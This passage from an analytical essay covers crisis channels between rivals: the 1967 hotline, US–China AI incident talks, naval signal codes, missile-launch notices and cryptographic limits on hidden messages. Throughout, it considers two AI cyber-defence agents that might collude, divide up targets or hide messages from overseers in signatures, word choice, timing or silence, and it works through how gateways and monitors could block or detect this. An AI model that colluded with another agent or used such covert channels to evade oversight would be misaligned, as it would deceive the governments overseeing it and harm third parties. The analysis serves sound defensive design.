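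Calling this collusion would be a stretch, because Washington already wanted a ceasefire and a clash between two nuclear powers would have harmed Israel and Syria too. But an ally looking on would have seen Moscow write to Washington in private and Washington then press its own partner. De-escalation between two rivals can disadvantage a third party even when neither rival intends it, and the third party can't read the messages to find out whether they did.

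American and Soviet negotiators anticipated this worry in the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, signed in June 1973. Article IV commits the two governments to urgent consultations if relations between them, or involving other countries, appear to risk nuclear war. Article V lets each of them tell its allies how the consultations are going but does not require it. Under Article VI, nothing in the agreement affects their existing obligations to allies. The negotiators had little reason to include that assurance unless they expected allies to ask for it. This evidence is indirect, however, and it concerns the agreement rather than the hotline, which could carry the same consultations without any such assurance.

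The same gap would exist on a channel between AI agents. If both governments kept a full log, each could check that its own agent had not bargained away its interests. But a third state whose networks the agents had agreed to attack could not see either log.

### The channel for AI incidents

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a crisis channel for incidents involving AI, announcing it at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Like the hotline, it is meant to link governments rather than AI agents.

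*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' short announcements. The White House wrote of "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council used the same phrase with "AI" in place of "SI", and *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, also referred to "AI-related incidents". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new term. The difference may be harmless, since both governments mean much the same technology. But a closed list works only if both sides attach the same meaning to every entry, and the governments have not yet published a common name for the subject.

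The United States and China have not published what would trigger an alert. Shortly before the summit, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported a proposal for notifications of AI incidents that threaten national security. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026), but he did not explain what would make an incident serious. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents the governments should report or what either should do after an alert. The form and content of the messages are also unsettled.

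Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In his reported remarks, he gave none of the missing details about the channel. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

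Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that these gaps are dangerous. According to EconoTimes's summary of his argument, the two countries have no shared criteria for when to notify each other and no common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Suppose Beijing learns that one of its agents has entered an American network by mistake. If it reports the intrusion, Washington has to decide whether the report is honest or a cover story. If it decides the incident is too small to report and Washington then finds the agent, the silence will look suspicious. An agreed threshold would make such silence less suspicious, because both sides would know which incidents could innocently go unreported. It would not help Washington judge whether a report is honest, since an attacker would send the same report.

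Outside experts have suggested limiting the messages by topic. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations, would restrict the channel to technical information about incidents. Using it would be voluntary and would create no enforceable commitments, so the messages would be cheap talk by design. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly said that cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, but warned that distrust could get in the way. Topic limits would make an offer to divide up targets improper, but an official who could write a free-form technical report could still include such an offer.

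Speed is another limitation. On 10 June 1967, Kosygin's threat took 17 minutes to reach Johnson after it was sent, even with operators on duty and the president close by. Two cyber-defence agents could disable each other's machines many times in that period. A channel between officials is therefore more likely to help after the first exchange of attacks, by letting governments explain what their agents did before anyone orders a larger retaliation. It would not replace a channel between the agents themselves.

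### When nobody answers

A channel is also of little use if one side won't answer. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defence ministry said a few days later that the United States had used force against the balloon and had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

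China refused the request in protest at what the United States had done. The equipment was working, and nobody had misunderstood the request. A better vocabulary would not have changed China's decision, but it might have made the refusal easier to interpret. An automatic receipt could have confirmed that the request had arrived, and a "refuse" message could have distinguished a decision not to talk from a delay in finding someone with the authority to do so.

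A common reply to this criticism is that governments answer hotlines more readily if they are used to talking. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need that habit before an emergency. The recommendations for an incident channel also call for routine exchanges to keep it "operationally warm". Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, draw on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese militaries have met since 1998 to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They find that the two countries can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them.

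That precedent also shows the limits of regular contact, which can give officials practice and familiar counterparts but which a government can suspend to show displeasure. China cancelled meetings under the maritime agreement in August 2022 in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. Six months later it declined Austin's call. The hotline offers some evidence that a channel can work without regular use. It had carried only tests before June 1967, yet it worked on the first morning of the war, apart from the confusion over "Comrade".

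Routine use also raises the risk of collusion between AI agents. Agents that exchange messages every day have more chances to develop a private code, and in a repeated game the prospect of future dealings makes a cartel worth keeping. Designers could reduce the risk of a private code by having the system send an identical test message at a fixed time each day, so that the agents choose neither the content nor the timing. This would keep the equipment in working order, but it would give the agents no practice in understanding each other.

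## Fixed signals between navies and between nuclear powers

Five years after the attack on the *Liberty*, the American and Soviet navies agreed on a set of fixed signals, a format that would also have suited Johnson's message about the attack. Each signal stands for one sentence, and some sentences have a blank for a course, a distance or a time. Pacific navies later adopted a similar code, and the nuclear powers use fixed formats to announce missile launches. These are the closest historical examples of a closed list of messages between armed rivals, although their users can also speak freely.

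### The 1972 agreement

American and Soviet warships followed each other at close range for much of the 1960s. In May 1967, Soviet destroyers scraped the American destroyer USS *Walker* on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The United States proposed talks in March 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to FAS. The negotiators then needed only two sessions of nine days each. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to naval staffs discussing practical matters away from political attention. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

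Most of the agreement concerns behaviour, not messages. Ships must stay out of the other side's formations and avoid manoeuvring in heavy traffic. Ships on surveillance must keep a safe distance, though the agreement gives no figure. Crews may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships or launch objects towards them. The two navies also report collisions to each other through their naval attachés and meet every year to review what went wrong. Because the signals are one provision among these, their effect is hard to measure separately.

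### Fifty-two sentences

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *International Code of Signals* (2020), the American edition of the signal book that ships of all nations use, lists the 52 special signals in an appendix. The US Navy reviewed them in 2020. The table shows some of them beside the eight-message list for the two cyber-defence agents.

| Signal | Meaning | Nearest entry on the agents' list |
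|---|---|---|
| PJ 3 | "Caution, I have a steering casualty" | Accident |
| UY 10 | "I am testing my gun systems" | Holding, loosely |
| MH 1 | "Request you not to cross my course ahead of me" | Request pause, loosely |
| YY 1 | "I would like to establish communications with you on Channel 16" | Call a human |
| ZF 1 | "I intend to conduct training exercises with you", using these signals | Test |
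| RT 3 | "I intend to pass you on your starboard side" | None |
| PS 2 | "I am engaged in hot pursuit" | None |

Sixteen of the 52 signals have a blank. A ship that sends UY 1, for example, adds the course on which it is about to launch or recover aircraft. A choice among 52 signals carries at most 5.7 bits, but a course in whole degrees can add almost 8.5 more, so the blank can hold more information than the choice of signal.

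Crews can send the signals by flag, by flashing light or sound in Morse code, by radio or through a loudhailer. At the standard rate for flashing light, forty letters a minute, a three-character signal takes about five seconds. Crews send the group YV 1 to show that what follows comes from a special code and not from the general signal book. According to a US Navy training manual hosted by Integrated Publishing, a crew questions a signal by sending YV 1 followed by ZL 3, and a sender can cancel a signal by repeating it after a cancelling group.

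Almost every signal describes what the sender is doing or is about to do. Twelve make a request, and nine of those ask the other ship to keep clear. No signal means "my last action was a mistake", so a ship can use PJ 3 to explain a fault that is still happening but not one that is over. There is no apology, no offer and no way to accept or refuse. A ship that receives a request can send ZL 1, which confirms only that it has understood. The captain who made the request has to watch what that ship does to find out whether it agrees. The signals also could not have expressed Johnson's message about the *Liberty*, because UY 1 announces a launch of aircraft but not their destination or purpose.

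The appendix also includes threats. Russian ships have four signals for foreign vessels in Russian waters, including SNO, which orders the vessel to leave or face "a force of arms". The signal for a submerged submarine is two series of three explosions, which take about seven minutes to deliver and give the submarine ten minutes to surface. These warnings are easier to interpret than Kosygin's threat of June 1967 because each one specifies what the captain must do to avoid an attack.

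Two captains would struggle to make a side deal using only this list, since it has no terms for an offer or an acceptance. But they can use YY 1 to move the conversation to voice radio, where they can say anything. The history of the 1972 signals therefore offers evidence about how a short list helps rivals avoid accidents, but very little about whether one can prevent collusion. The public code is a safeguard that the hotline lacked, because any ship close enough to see the flags can look up what they mean.

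### One encounter, signal by signal

The following encounter is invented, but every signal in it comes from the 2020 table. An American carrier is steaming with its escorts while a Russian destroyer watches from astern.

1. The destroyer sends RT 7 with the figure 5. It will approach on the carrier's starboard side, to a distance of 500 metres.
2. The carrier replies with ZL 1. It has understood, but it has not agreed to anything.
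3. The carrier sends UY 1 with the course 090. It is preparing to launch aircraft while heading due east, and will be reluctant to turn until it has finished.
4. The carrier adds MH 1, asking the destroyer not to cross ahead of it.
5. The destroyer draws level and then swings towards the carrier's bow. It sends PJ 3, the steering casualty, followed by QF 1: "Caution, I have stopped engines."
6. The carrier sends RU 4, meaning that its formation is preparing to turn to port, away from the destroyer.
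7. The destroyer replies with ZL 1.

Without the fifth step, the carrier's captain would have seen only a rival warship ignoring a request and cutting across the bow during a launch. PJ 3 gives the captain an innocent explanation within seconds, part of which can be checked by watching whether the destroyer stays stopped. If the fault was real, the two navies can deal with blame and repairs later through their attachés.

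Most of these signals are easier to believe than "I am holding". A captain who plans to pass to starboard wants the other captain to expect it, because neither wants a collision. RT 3 therefore passes both of the tests that Farrell and Rabin describe, since it is self-committing and self-signalling. Signals that report faults are less credible. A captain who does not want to give way could send PJ 1, "I am unable to alter course to my starboard", and leave the other ship to move. A false report of a steering failure could likewise excuse a deliberate swing. The other crew can see that the destroyer has stopped, but not whether its rudder is broken.

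### The Pacific code of 2014

In 2013 a Chinese naval ship nearly collided with an American cruiser, according to a Stars and Stripes report on the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. Naval chiefs approved the code in April 2014 at a meeting of the Western Pacific Naval Symposium in Qingdao. It covers chance meetings between the naval ships and aircraft of different countries, including China, Japan, Russia and the United States.

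*洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0* (2019), a Japanese blog post, reprints much of the English text of the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES). Ships call each other on VHF channel 16 and, unless they agree otherwise, speak English. The caller gives the name of the ship it is calling, or "unknown station" with a position, course and speed, and then its own call sign. It then gives its message and ends with "over" if it wants a reply or "out" if it does not. Crews should use a "Selected Signals Vocabulary" for the message where possible. One entry is "alpha", which warns that divers are in the water, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Asia-Pacific navies sign agreement to improve communication*. A draft that Reuters obtained also had ships firing green, yellow and red flares in different situations, according to gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent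 conflicts*.

A crew can also say something outside this vocabulary by first sending "DESIG", which tells the receiver to take the next words as ordinary speech. Captains decide whether to exchange positions and intentions. The code is not legally binding, and the symposium does not arbitrate disputes about it.

The United States and China cited the code in a memorandum on air and sea encounters that they signed in November 2014, and they added an annex on aircraft in 2015. The Diplomat's *US China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) points out that pilots need to follow the annex's rules only "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements". The annex also asks aircrews to avoid uncivil language and unfriendly gestures, which are also a kind of message.

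### Did incidents become rarer?

American officials thought the 1972 agreement worked. In 1985 Navy Secretary John Lehman said incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. But the navies decided for themselves what counted as an incident, and there was no similar pair of rival fleets without an agreement to compare them with.

Several other things could explain a fall in incidents. Relations between the two governments improved in the early 1970s. Captains now knew that if they had a collision, their superiors would have to answer for it at the next annual meeting. The Soviet navy was sending more ships far from home, so it had more to lose from reckless behaviour. The agreement also banned simulated attacks, which could have reduced incidents even if no crew had ever hoisted a special signal.

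The war of October 1973 is evidence that better relations were not the whole explanation. American and Soviet ships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean while their governments backed opposite sides, and Washington raised the alert level of its forces, but the two fleets did not clash. They had not clashed in the Mediterranean in June 1967 either, before the agreement existed. The record is consistent with the agreement having helped, but it does not show how much its signals contributed.

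Evidence on the Pacific code is thinner. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *US Vice Chief of Naval Operations Urges Code for Unplanned Encounters* (2015) records that in May 2015 Admiral Michelle Howard, the US Navy's second most senior officer, called the code a success between China and the United States. But she was urging wider use of the code at the time, and it had been adopted only a year earlier.

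### When a crew does not want to be understood

In February 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped the American cruiser *Yorktown* and destroyer *Caron* in the Black Sea. The Soviets had warned the Americans by radio, and the Americans understood the warning. The two governments disagreed about whether foreign warships could pass through those waters without permission, and the Soviet navy bumped the ships to assert its government's position. The following year the governments agreed on a common reading of the law, which did more to address the cause of the collision than any signal could have.

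In April 2014, a Russian aircraft made repeated low passes near the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Black Sea and did not answer the ship's radio calls. *The Limits of Pacific Maritime Law*, from the Institute for Maritime and Ocean Affairs, sarcastically cites Russian "forbearance" in that episode as proof that the 1972 agreement is ironclad. Four years later, the Chinese destroyer *Lanzhou* came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer *Decatur* in the South China Sea. Both countries had approved the Pacific code, and the ships were in radio contact.

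The codes may still be useful despite such cases. *Conduct for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES)* (Chuck Hill's CG Blog, 2014) concedes that the Pacific code cannot prevent deliberate provocation but suggests that it may help crews tell provocation from accident. If a crew can easily report a steering failure but doesn't, an innocent explanation becomes less likely.

A ship's failure to answer a signal can still be innocent. In December 2018 Japan accused a South Korean destroyer of aiming its fire-control radar at a Japanese patrol aircraft, an action the Pacific code advises captains to avoid. South Korea denied it. The Japanese crew had radioed the ship and received no reply. South Korea said the signal was weak and its sailors thought the call was for the coast guard. Both countries were US allies and had approved the code, yet they argued over the facts for years. In 2024 they agreed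 to prevent a repetition by following the code.

The larger gap in the Pacific code is that it does not apply to civilian law-enforcement vessels and aircraft. *Code for unplanned encounters at sea and its practical limitations* notes that these are involved in most maritime incidents in the East and South China Seas. In 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised to develop norms for coast guards, but six years later none existed. A government can therefore press a territorial claim with a coast guard ship without breaking its navy's promises. Rival states could similarly use unregistered AI agents if a channel covered only the agents that both sides had registered.

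### Notices between nuclear powers

Ships in sight of each other can check most signals by looking. A missile launch gives the other side only minutes to work out what it is seeing, so the nuclear powers exchange notices beforehand. In September 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital, and the centres began work the following year. Duty officers staff them around the clock and exchange written notifications over a dedicated link. Unlike the leaders' hotline, the centres handle mainly routine business.

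A 1988 agreement specifies the few fields in the notice each side must send before it launches a long-range ballistic missile from land or from a submarine.

| Field | What the sender must enter | Type of entry |
|---|---|---|
| Planned date | A date at least 24 hours ahead; the notice remains valid for four days, counting from that date | Set form |
| Launch area, from land | The area of the launch | Place name |
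| Launch area, from a submarine | A quarter of an ocean, or a sea or bay | Choice from a short list, in effect |
| Impact area | Coordinates of its boundary, or the centre and radius of a circle | Numbers; the sender decides the size |

None of these required fields needs free text. For a test from California towards the Marshall Islands, the American centre would enter the date, the launch base and the coordinates of an area of the Pacific, but would not have to explain the purpose of the test. The United States does not need to send a second message if it cancels the launch or delays it within the four days.

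The submarine field can reassure a rival without giving away a secret. It names only a quarter of an ocean, which is enough for Moscow to know which launch to expect but far too large an area in which to find the submarine. The impact field is less tightly controlled. If a sender can place the centre of a circle anywhere in a square of ten degrees by ten, to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude, it can choose from 360,000 positions. That choice could carry a hidden message of about 18 bits, although no evidence suggests that either government has sent one.

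Russian radar crews can see roughly where a missile came from and where it is heading, so they can compare a launch with its notice. This makes true notices useful and false ones risky to send. The notice still has to reach the crews, however. Before launching a scientific rocket in January 1995, Norway notified Russia through diplomatic channels, but the message did not reach the radar station. Russian crews mistook the rocket for a possible missile attack, and the alarm went as far as President Boris Yeltsin.

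The centres can also carry messages that fit no format. Under the 1987 agreement, either side may send additional communications as a display of good will, and all messages are confidential unless both sides decide otherwise. The two governments extended the link to serious cyber incidents in 2013. On 31 October 2016, the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow about interference in the coming presidential election. Officials had to write that warning in ordinary language. They can describe a planned missile launch with a date and two places, but they have no comparable set of fields for a cyber operation, which the two cyber-defence agents would need to describe.

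Much of the centres' later traffic came from New START, the 2010 treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons. By early 2023, the two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under it, many about the location and status of individual missiles and bombers. Russia suspended its participation that February and stopped sending notifications, and the United States withheld most of its own from June. The treaty expired in February 2026. Its expiry did not cancel the 1988 agreement on launches or a 1989 agreement under which each side announces major exercises with its heavy bombers, because both are separate from New START. When New START notifications stopped in 2023, Russia said it would keep sending launch notices, and the United States said it would keep sending both launch and exercise notices.

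### A signal book for autonomous weapons

In a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. They were mainly concerned with military systems that act at sea and in the air without direct human control. When such a system does something alarming, the other side has to decide whether a commander ordered it, the software did it without orders, or something broke. An agreement could make these systems more predictable by setting rules for their behaviour.

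The existing codes apply to uncrewed craft to a limited extent. The Pacific code counts unmanned aircraft as naval aircraft, but naval aircraft do not normally use its signal groups, so a drone would follow the ordinary rules of air navigation. An uncrewed ship using the 1972 list could send PJ 3 if its rudder failed, but the list has no signal for reporting that the ship's software had misidentified a target.

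A list for autonomous systems would need at least three kinds of message that the naval lists lack. One would state whether the machine is acting alone, under supervision, or under the control of a person who has just taken over. Another would report that an action was unintended, with a blank for the time and place. The third would announce a limit, such as the distance at which the system will treat an approaching vessel as a threat. Governments may be reluctant to send the third kind because an opponent would also learn how close it could safely come.

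Horowitz and Scharre did not draw up a signal book, and later work has mostly moved towards other measures. A 2023 workshop report by Sarah Shoker and colleagues on confidence-building for AI discussed crisis hotlines and sharing information about incidents. That year's American-led political declaration on military AI commits governments to being able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Neither document contains a list of signals, and no government appears to have published one for encounters between autonomous weapons.

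Whoever writes a signal code for uncrewed boats will have to decide how much a report of malfunction should excuse. A captain who fakes a steering failure puts a crew at risk and may have to account for it to the other navy, while a state that rams a rival's ship with an uncrewed boat and then reports a software fault risks only the boat. The rival would want to see the boat's records before accepting the explanation, but those records could reveal how the boat's weapons work.

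## Treaty sensors and the search for a channel with no hidden messages

The sender of a missile-launch notice chooses the coordinates and could hide a message in that choice. American weapons engineers ran into the same problem in the 1970s with a much smaller message, a yes or no from a sensor in a missile silo. Cryptographers have since learned to remove almost all the room for hidden content from a message's form, but not from the choice of which message to send or when to send it.

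### A sensor for two governments that distrusted each other

In 1978, the United States was considering a plan to let the Soviet Union count its Minuteman missiles without learning where they were. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, later described the problem in *The history of subliminal channels* (1998). According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, giant trucks would have moved 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos, and observers could not have told which trucks were loaded. The Soviet Union would have had to hit every silo to be sure of destroying the missiles.

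Each silo would contain a Soviet sensor package that reported one bit of information, missile or no missile. The package would sign its report, and an American facility would forward it to Moscow. A digital signature is a string of digits that the signer computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. Moscow needed signatures because the Americans could otherwise have reported a full silo as empty. The Americans needed to be sure that the package was sending nothing else to Moscow with the report.

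Engineers faced similar demands with seismic sensors for monitoring a ban on nuclear tests. In Anderson's description, the sensors sit in a steel tube inside a drill hole filled with concrete, so that they can detect tampering. The package generates its signing key only after both sides have sealed it, so neither government can disown a reading by claiming that an official defected with the key. Under some proposals, one side would build several packages and the other would take a sample of them apart. If one of ten packages is rigged and the other side picks nine to dismantle, the rigged one has a one-in-ten chance of being installed.

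Simmons's *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* reports a complete solution to forged readings. Each party adds its own authentication to the data and has to trust only the part it added. Nobody can forge a reading undetected unless all the parties conspire, and none of the data has to be kept secret from anyone. This establishes that a reading is genuine, but not that the message carries no other information.

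### Ten bits too many

Simmons noticed a gap in the silo plan while Sandia was working on the hardware. The Americans could read each report, but the signature beside it looked like random digits, and some schemes allow many valid signatures for the same report. A Soviet-designed package could therefore hide a message in its choice of signature. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

Ten hidden bits could identify one of 1,000 silos, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Even two bits would narrow a missile's position to about 250 silos. If Moscow had located all the missiles, it could have aimed at 100 silos instead of 1,000. Simmons recalled that the earliest methods could hide only a couple of bits. By 1998, the most popular signature schemes could potentially hide a couple of hundred, enough to give the locations of about 20 silos.

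Simmons published the idea in 1984 as a puzzle about two prisoners planning an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters but insists on reading everything, and hopes to fool one of them with a forged letter. The prisoners agree on condition that they can authenticate their letters, and then hide their plans in the authentication. In *On The Limits of Steganography*, Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) call the puzzle a ruse to interest academics in a problem from classified work on treaty verification.

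To send hidden messages, the prisoners give up some protection against forgery. Simmons's *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* summarizes the result that hiding *l* bits in a message with *r* bits of authentication leaves only *r* − *l* bits to authenticate it. Suppose *r* is 20, so a forger has about one chance in a million of succeeding. If the sender hides ten bits, that chance rises to about one in a thousand. The visible message does not change, and finding the hidden one can be as hard as breaking the cipher.

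Some details of the silo plan are uncertain because, according to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), Simmons wrote his account about 20 years after the discovery and could no longer follow some of his own notes. He may also have confused the Minuteman with the later MX missile. The National Security Agency, which had worked on the protocol, accepted that the hidden message was possible in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. The United States never used the plan, which Simmons attributed to its cost rather than the flaw he had found.

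Anderson writes that a later missile treaty relied on spot checks, in which the Russians could name, say, 20 silos and have them uncapped for their satellites to see. This method puts no foreign device in the silo that could send a hidden message, but it gives a less exact count. If 100 of 1,000 silos hold missiles, a sample of 20 contains two missiles on average, and six or more about 1% of the time. If the host has cheated and filled 300, the sample contains six or more only 58% of the time.

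### One valid form for each message

The main remedy is to allow exactly one valid form for each permitted message. If a message has *F* valid forms, the sender can hide up to log₂ *F* bits by choosing among them. Suppose each of the eight messages on the cyber-defence agents' list had 1,024 valid signatures. One transmission could then carry 13 bits, 3 in the choice of message and 10 in the choice of signature. With one valid signature per message, it could carry only the 3 bits in the choice of message.

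For the two agents, the remedy could work as follows:

1. Each agent receives a signing key that it did not choose, because the choice of key could itself carry a message.
2. The designers fix one exact encoding for every message on the list, with no greeting, variable spacing or optional field.
3. The channel adds the number of the current time slot, so that nobody can pass off an old "holding" as a new one.
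4. The agent picks a message and signs it, using a scheme in which only one signature is valid for each text and key.
5. A gateway that neither agent controls checks the encoding and the signature, and drops anything that does not match.

The gateway is necessary because two colluding agents would accept each other's irregular signatures. Each government could run its own gateway and require every message to pass through both, so one honest gateway could block any irregular signature.

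Anderson recommends deterministic signature schemes, such as RSA, where hidden content would be unacceptable. A deterministic program produces the same signature every time it signs the same text. But a rigged program could produce a different signature, and the gateway would not detect this if that signature also passed the check. The scheme therefore has to allow only one valid signature for each text. *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective* (2017) includes a proof that tampered signing software can leak practically no information under such a scheme, provided its signatures still have to pass the check.

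Simmons was less sure that anyone could reduce the hidden capacity to zero. In *Results concerning the bandwidth of subliminal channels* (1998), he asked whether a "subliminal-free" channel might be a contradiction in terms. An agent could, for example, send an invalid signature on purpose, and its accomplice might learn something from the rejection. If the gateway treats a rejected message like silence, this trick gives the agent no extra option, but the agent can still signal by staying silent.

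This remedy is much harder to apply to free-form messages. If a designer permits both "I am withdrawing" and "I am pulling back", the choice between them can carry one hidden bit. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), messages between language-model agents can typically hide several bits per token (a word or part of one). At three bits per token, a 100-token incident report could hide 300 bits.

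Tailor (2026), in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, tested a stricter channel for such agents. A small verifier admits a message only with a cryptographic proof that the message follows a fixed policy, uses standard metadata and takes any randomness from a public schedule. In the strictest setting, a decoder looking for hidden content had zero measured advantage, but the median turn took 27.53 seconds. When the system required proofs for only a sample of turns, the others took less than a millisecond. Tailor also derived the minimum leakage that remains whenever the sender can choose between permitted alternatives. A closed list needs no such proof, because the gateway only has to look up the message and check its signature.

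### Poker without secret partners

Rivals may want to do more than exchange signed statements. The two cyber-defence agents, for example, might want to check whether they are tracking the same malware without revealing anything else about it. Cryptographic protocols allow such comparisons, but they need random numbers, and it is easy to hide information in messages that look random.

*Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) resolved this conflict for games such as poker by dividing the protocol into two phases. In the first, before anyone has any cards, the players generate the random values they will need and lock them in. They could hide messages at this stage, but they know nothing yet that they could not have told each other before the protocol began. In the second, every message is public, and everything in it except the player's own move has only one acceptable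 value. Honest players stop the game if they see any other value.

The protocol guarantees that cheating players can communicate no more than they could if each played from a separate room through a trusted dealer. They can still agree on a strategy beforehand, compare notes afterwards and signal through their moves. A player with five cards can choose among 32 combinations of cards to exchange, so the choice can carry 5 bits, though exchanging the wrong cards to send a message may lose the hand.

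A crisis line would struggle to meet the conditions for this guarantee. At least one player must be honest, so if both cyber-defence agents were colluding, an overseer would have to join the protocol. The game must also have a fixed end, so a permanent line would have to consist of separate sessions, each with its own preparation. Everyone must see every move, but cyber operations are largely secret. Lepinski and colleagues proved that the guarantee is impossible for some games without these properties.

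The players also need sealed physical envelopes in the first phase, so that no player can know an accomplice's keys. Public messages alone cannot provide the guarantee for every game. Alwen, shelat and Visconti explain in *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model* that envelopes would be hard to use safely, because somebody would have to control how they travel, when they arrive, whether they are marked and even how warm they are.

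### A mediator that adds randomness

Alwen, shelat and Visconti proposed a digital alternative in 2008, in which every message passes through a mediator that adds fresh randomness. This preserves the official content but destroys any pattern the sender has hidden in the message's form, much as retyping a letter removes a code in the handwriting.

If the mediator is honest, colluding players gain no way to communicate beyond what the task allows, except by quitting early. A corrupt mediator could pass secret messages between them, but it could not read honest players' secrets or falsify their results. Two governments might accept a mediator on those terms, since they would lose only the protection against collusion if it were corrupt.

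The 2008 protocols covered two basic two-party tasks: committing to a value without revealing it, and proving a statement without revealing the evidence. *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model*, by Alwen, Katz and colleagues, extended the approach to any joint calculation the following year. Its guarantee applies even if every player is corrupt, provided the mediator is honest, so it suits a line with only two agents better than the poker protocol does.

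However, the mediator has to do a lot of work for each message. It carries out a joint cryptographic calculation with the sender, gives the other players locked copies, and proves that everyone received the same thing. The players also need a reliable way to learn each other's public keys. Without one, a corrupt mediator could split them into groups and run a separate calculation with each.

A player can also signal by quitting. In the 2008 version, a player can convey about log₂ *r* bits by choosing when to leave a protocol of *r* rounds. With 1,024 rounds, that is ten bits, enough to identify a silo. The later protocol reduces this to one bit by concealing until the end that anybody has left. That delay may be acceptable in an auction, but in a crisis A's agent would need to know at once that B's agent had stopped taking part.

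### Choice, timing and silence

Even if each message has only one valid form, an agent still decides which message to send, when to send it and whether to send anything. The choice of message has to remain, because an agent with only one possible message could not tell its rival whether it was "holding" or "withdrawing".

An overseer can instead look for a code in the receiver's behaviour. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) describes private codes that no monitor can detect better than chance from the messages alone. It proposes comparing how a suspected partner and an outsider respond to messages in the same position. On a crisis line, an overseer could replay the log to a fresh agent. If a "test" message at three in the morning changed what B's agent did but not what the fresh agent did, the original pair might share a code.

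Timing can carry more information than the message itself. If an agent may send one message at any second of the day, its choice of second can carry up to 16.4 bits. Random delays only partly protect against this. If a gateway delays each message by a random time of up to a minute, sending times a minute apart remain distinguishable, which leaves 1,440 a day to choose from. On Multicians, a website about the early operating system Multics, a developer recalls a demonstration in which one program passed typed words to another through a timing channel. Some letters came out wrong, but a colleague pointed out that suitable coding could overcome the noise.

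Fixed time slots have a similar effect but make the delay predictable. The gateway releases messages only at set moments, so the agents cannot signal with smaller differences in timing. The table gives the limits for the eight-message list, counting silence as a ninth option in each slot.

| Slot length | Average wait | Most bits in a day | Time needed to name one of 1,000 silos |
|---|---|---|---|
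| 1 second | 0.5 seconds | 274,000 | 4 seconds |
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 4,565 | 4 minutes |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 76 | 4 hours |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 3.2 | 4 days |

Long slots would suit a treaty sensor, whose readings can usually wait, but would be little use to two agents that can disable each other's machines within seconds. Designers of secure computers have often tolerated hidden channels slower than one bit a second, but an agent sending at that limit could identify a silo in about ten seconds.

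A rate limit reduces capacity while keeping the average wait for a slot at half a second. If each agent may send only three messages a day, one-second slots can carry at most 56 bits a day instead of 274,000, which is less than hourly slots carry without a limit. But an agent that has already reported an accident, requested a pause and accepted one could not announce that it was withdrawing that day. The designers could exempt "call a human", since every use would bring a witness. A rate limit also cannot prevent a single well-timed signal, because even one message a day in one-second slots can carry 19 bits.

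Designers can discourage signalling by silence by requiring a message in every slot, with "holding" as the routine entry that does not count towards the limit. The gateway would alert people whenever an agent missed a slot. This barely reduces the channel's capacity, but agents could no longer signal by silence unnoticed. The gateway should not fill a missed slot with its own "holding" message. That would stop colluders from using silence, but it could also reassure B's agent just as A's was preparing to attack.

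## Spectrum auctions and airline fares: vocabularies cut to stop collusion

In the 1990s, American regulators faced a problem similar to the treaty engineers'. Companies bidding for radio licences and airlines listing their fares were hiding messages in ordinary business data to tell each other where not to compete. In both cases, the regulators removed some of the messages the companies could send, and economists later studied how the companies responded.

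### Market numbers in the last three digits

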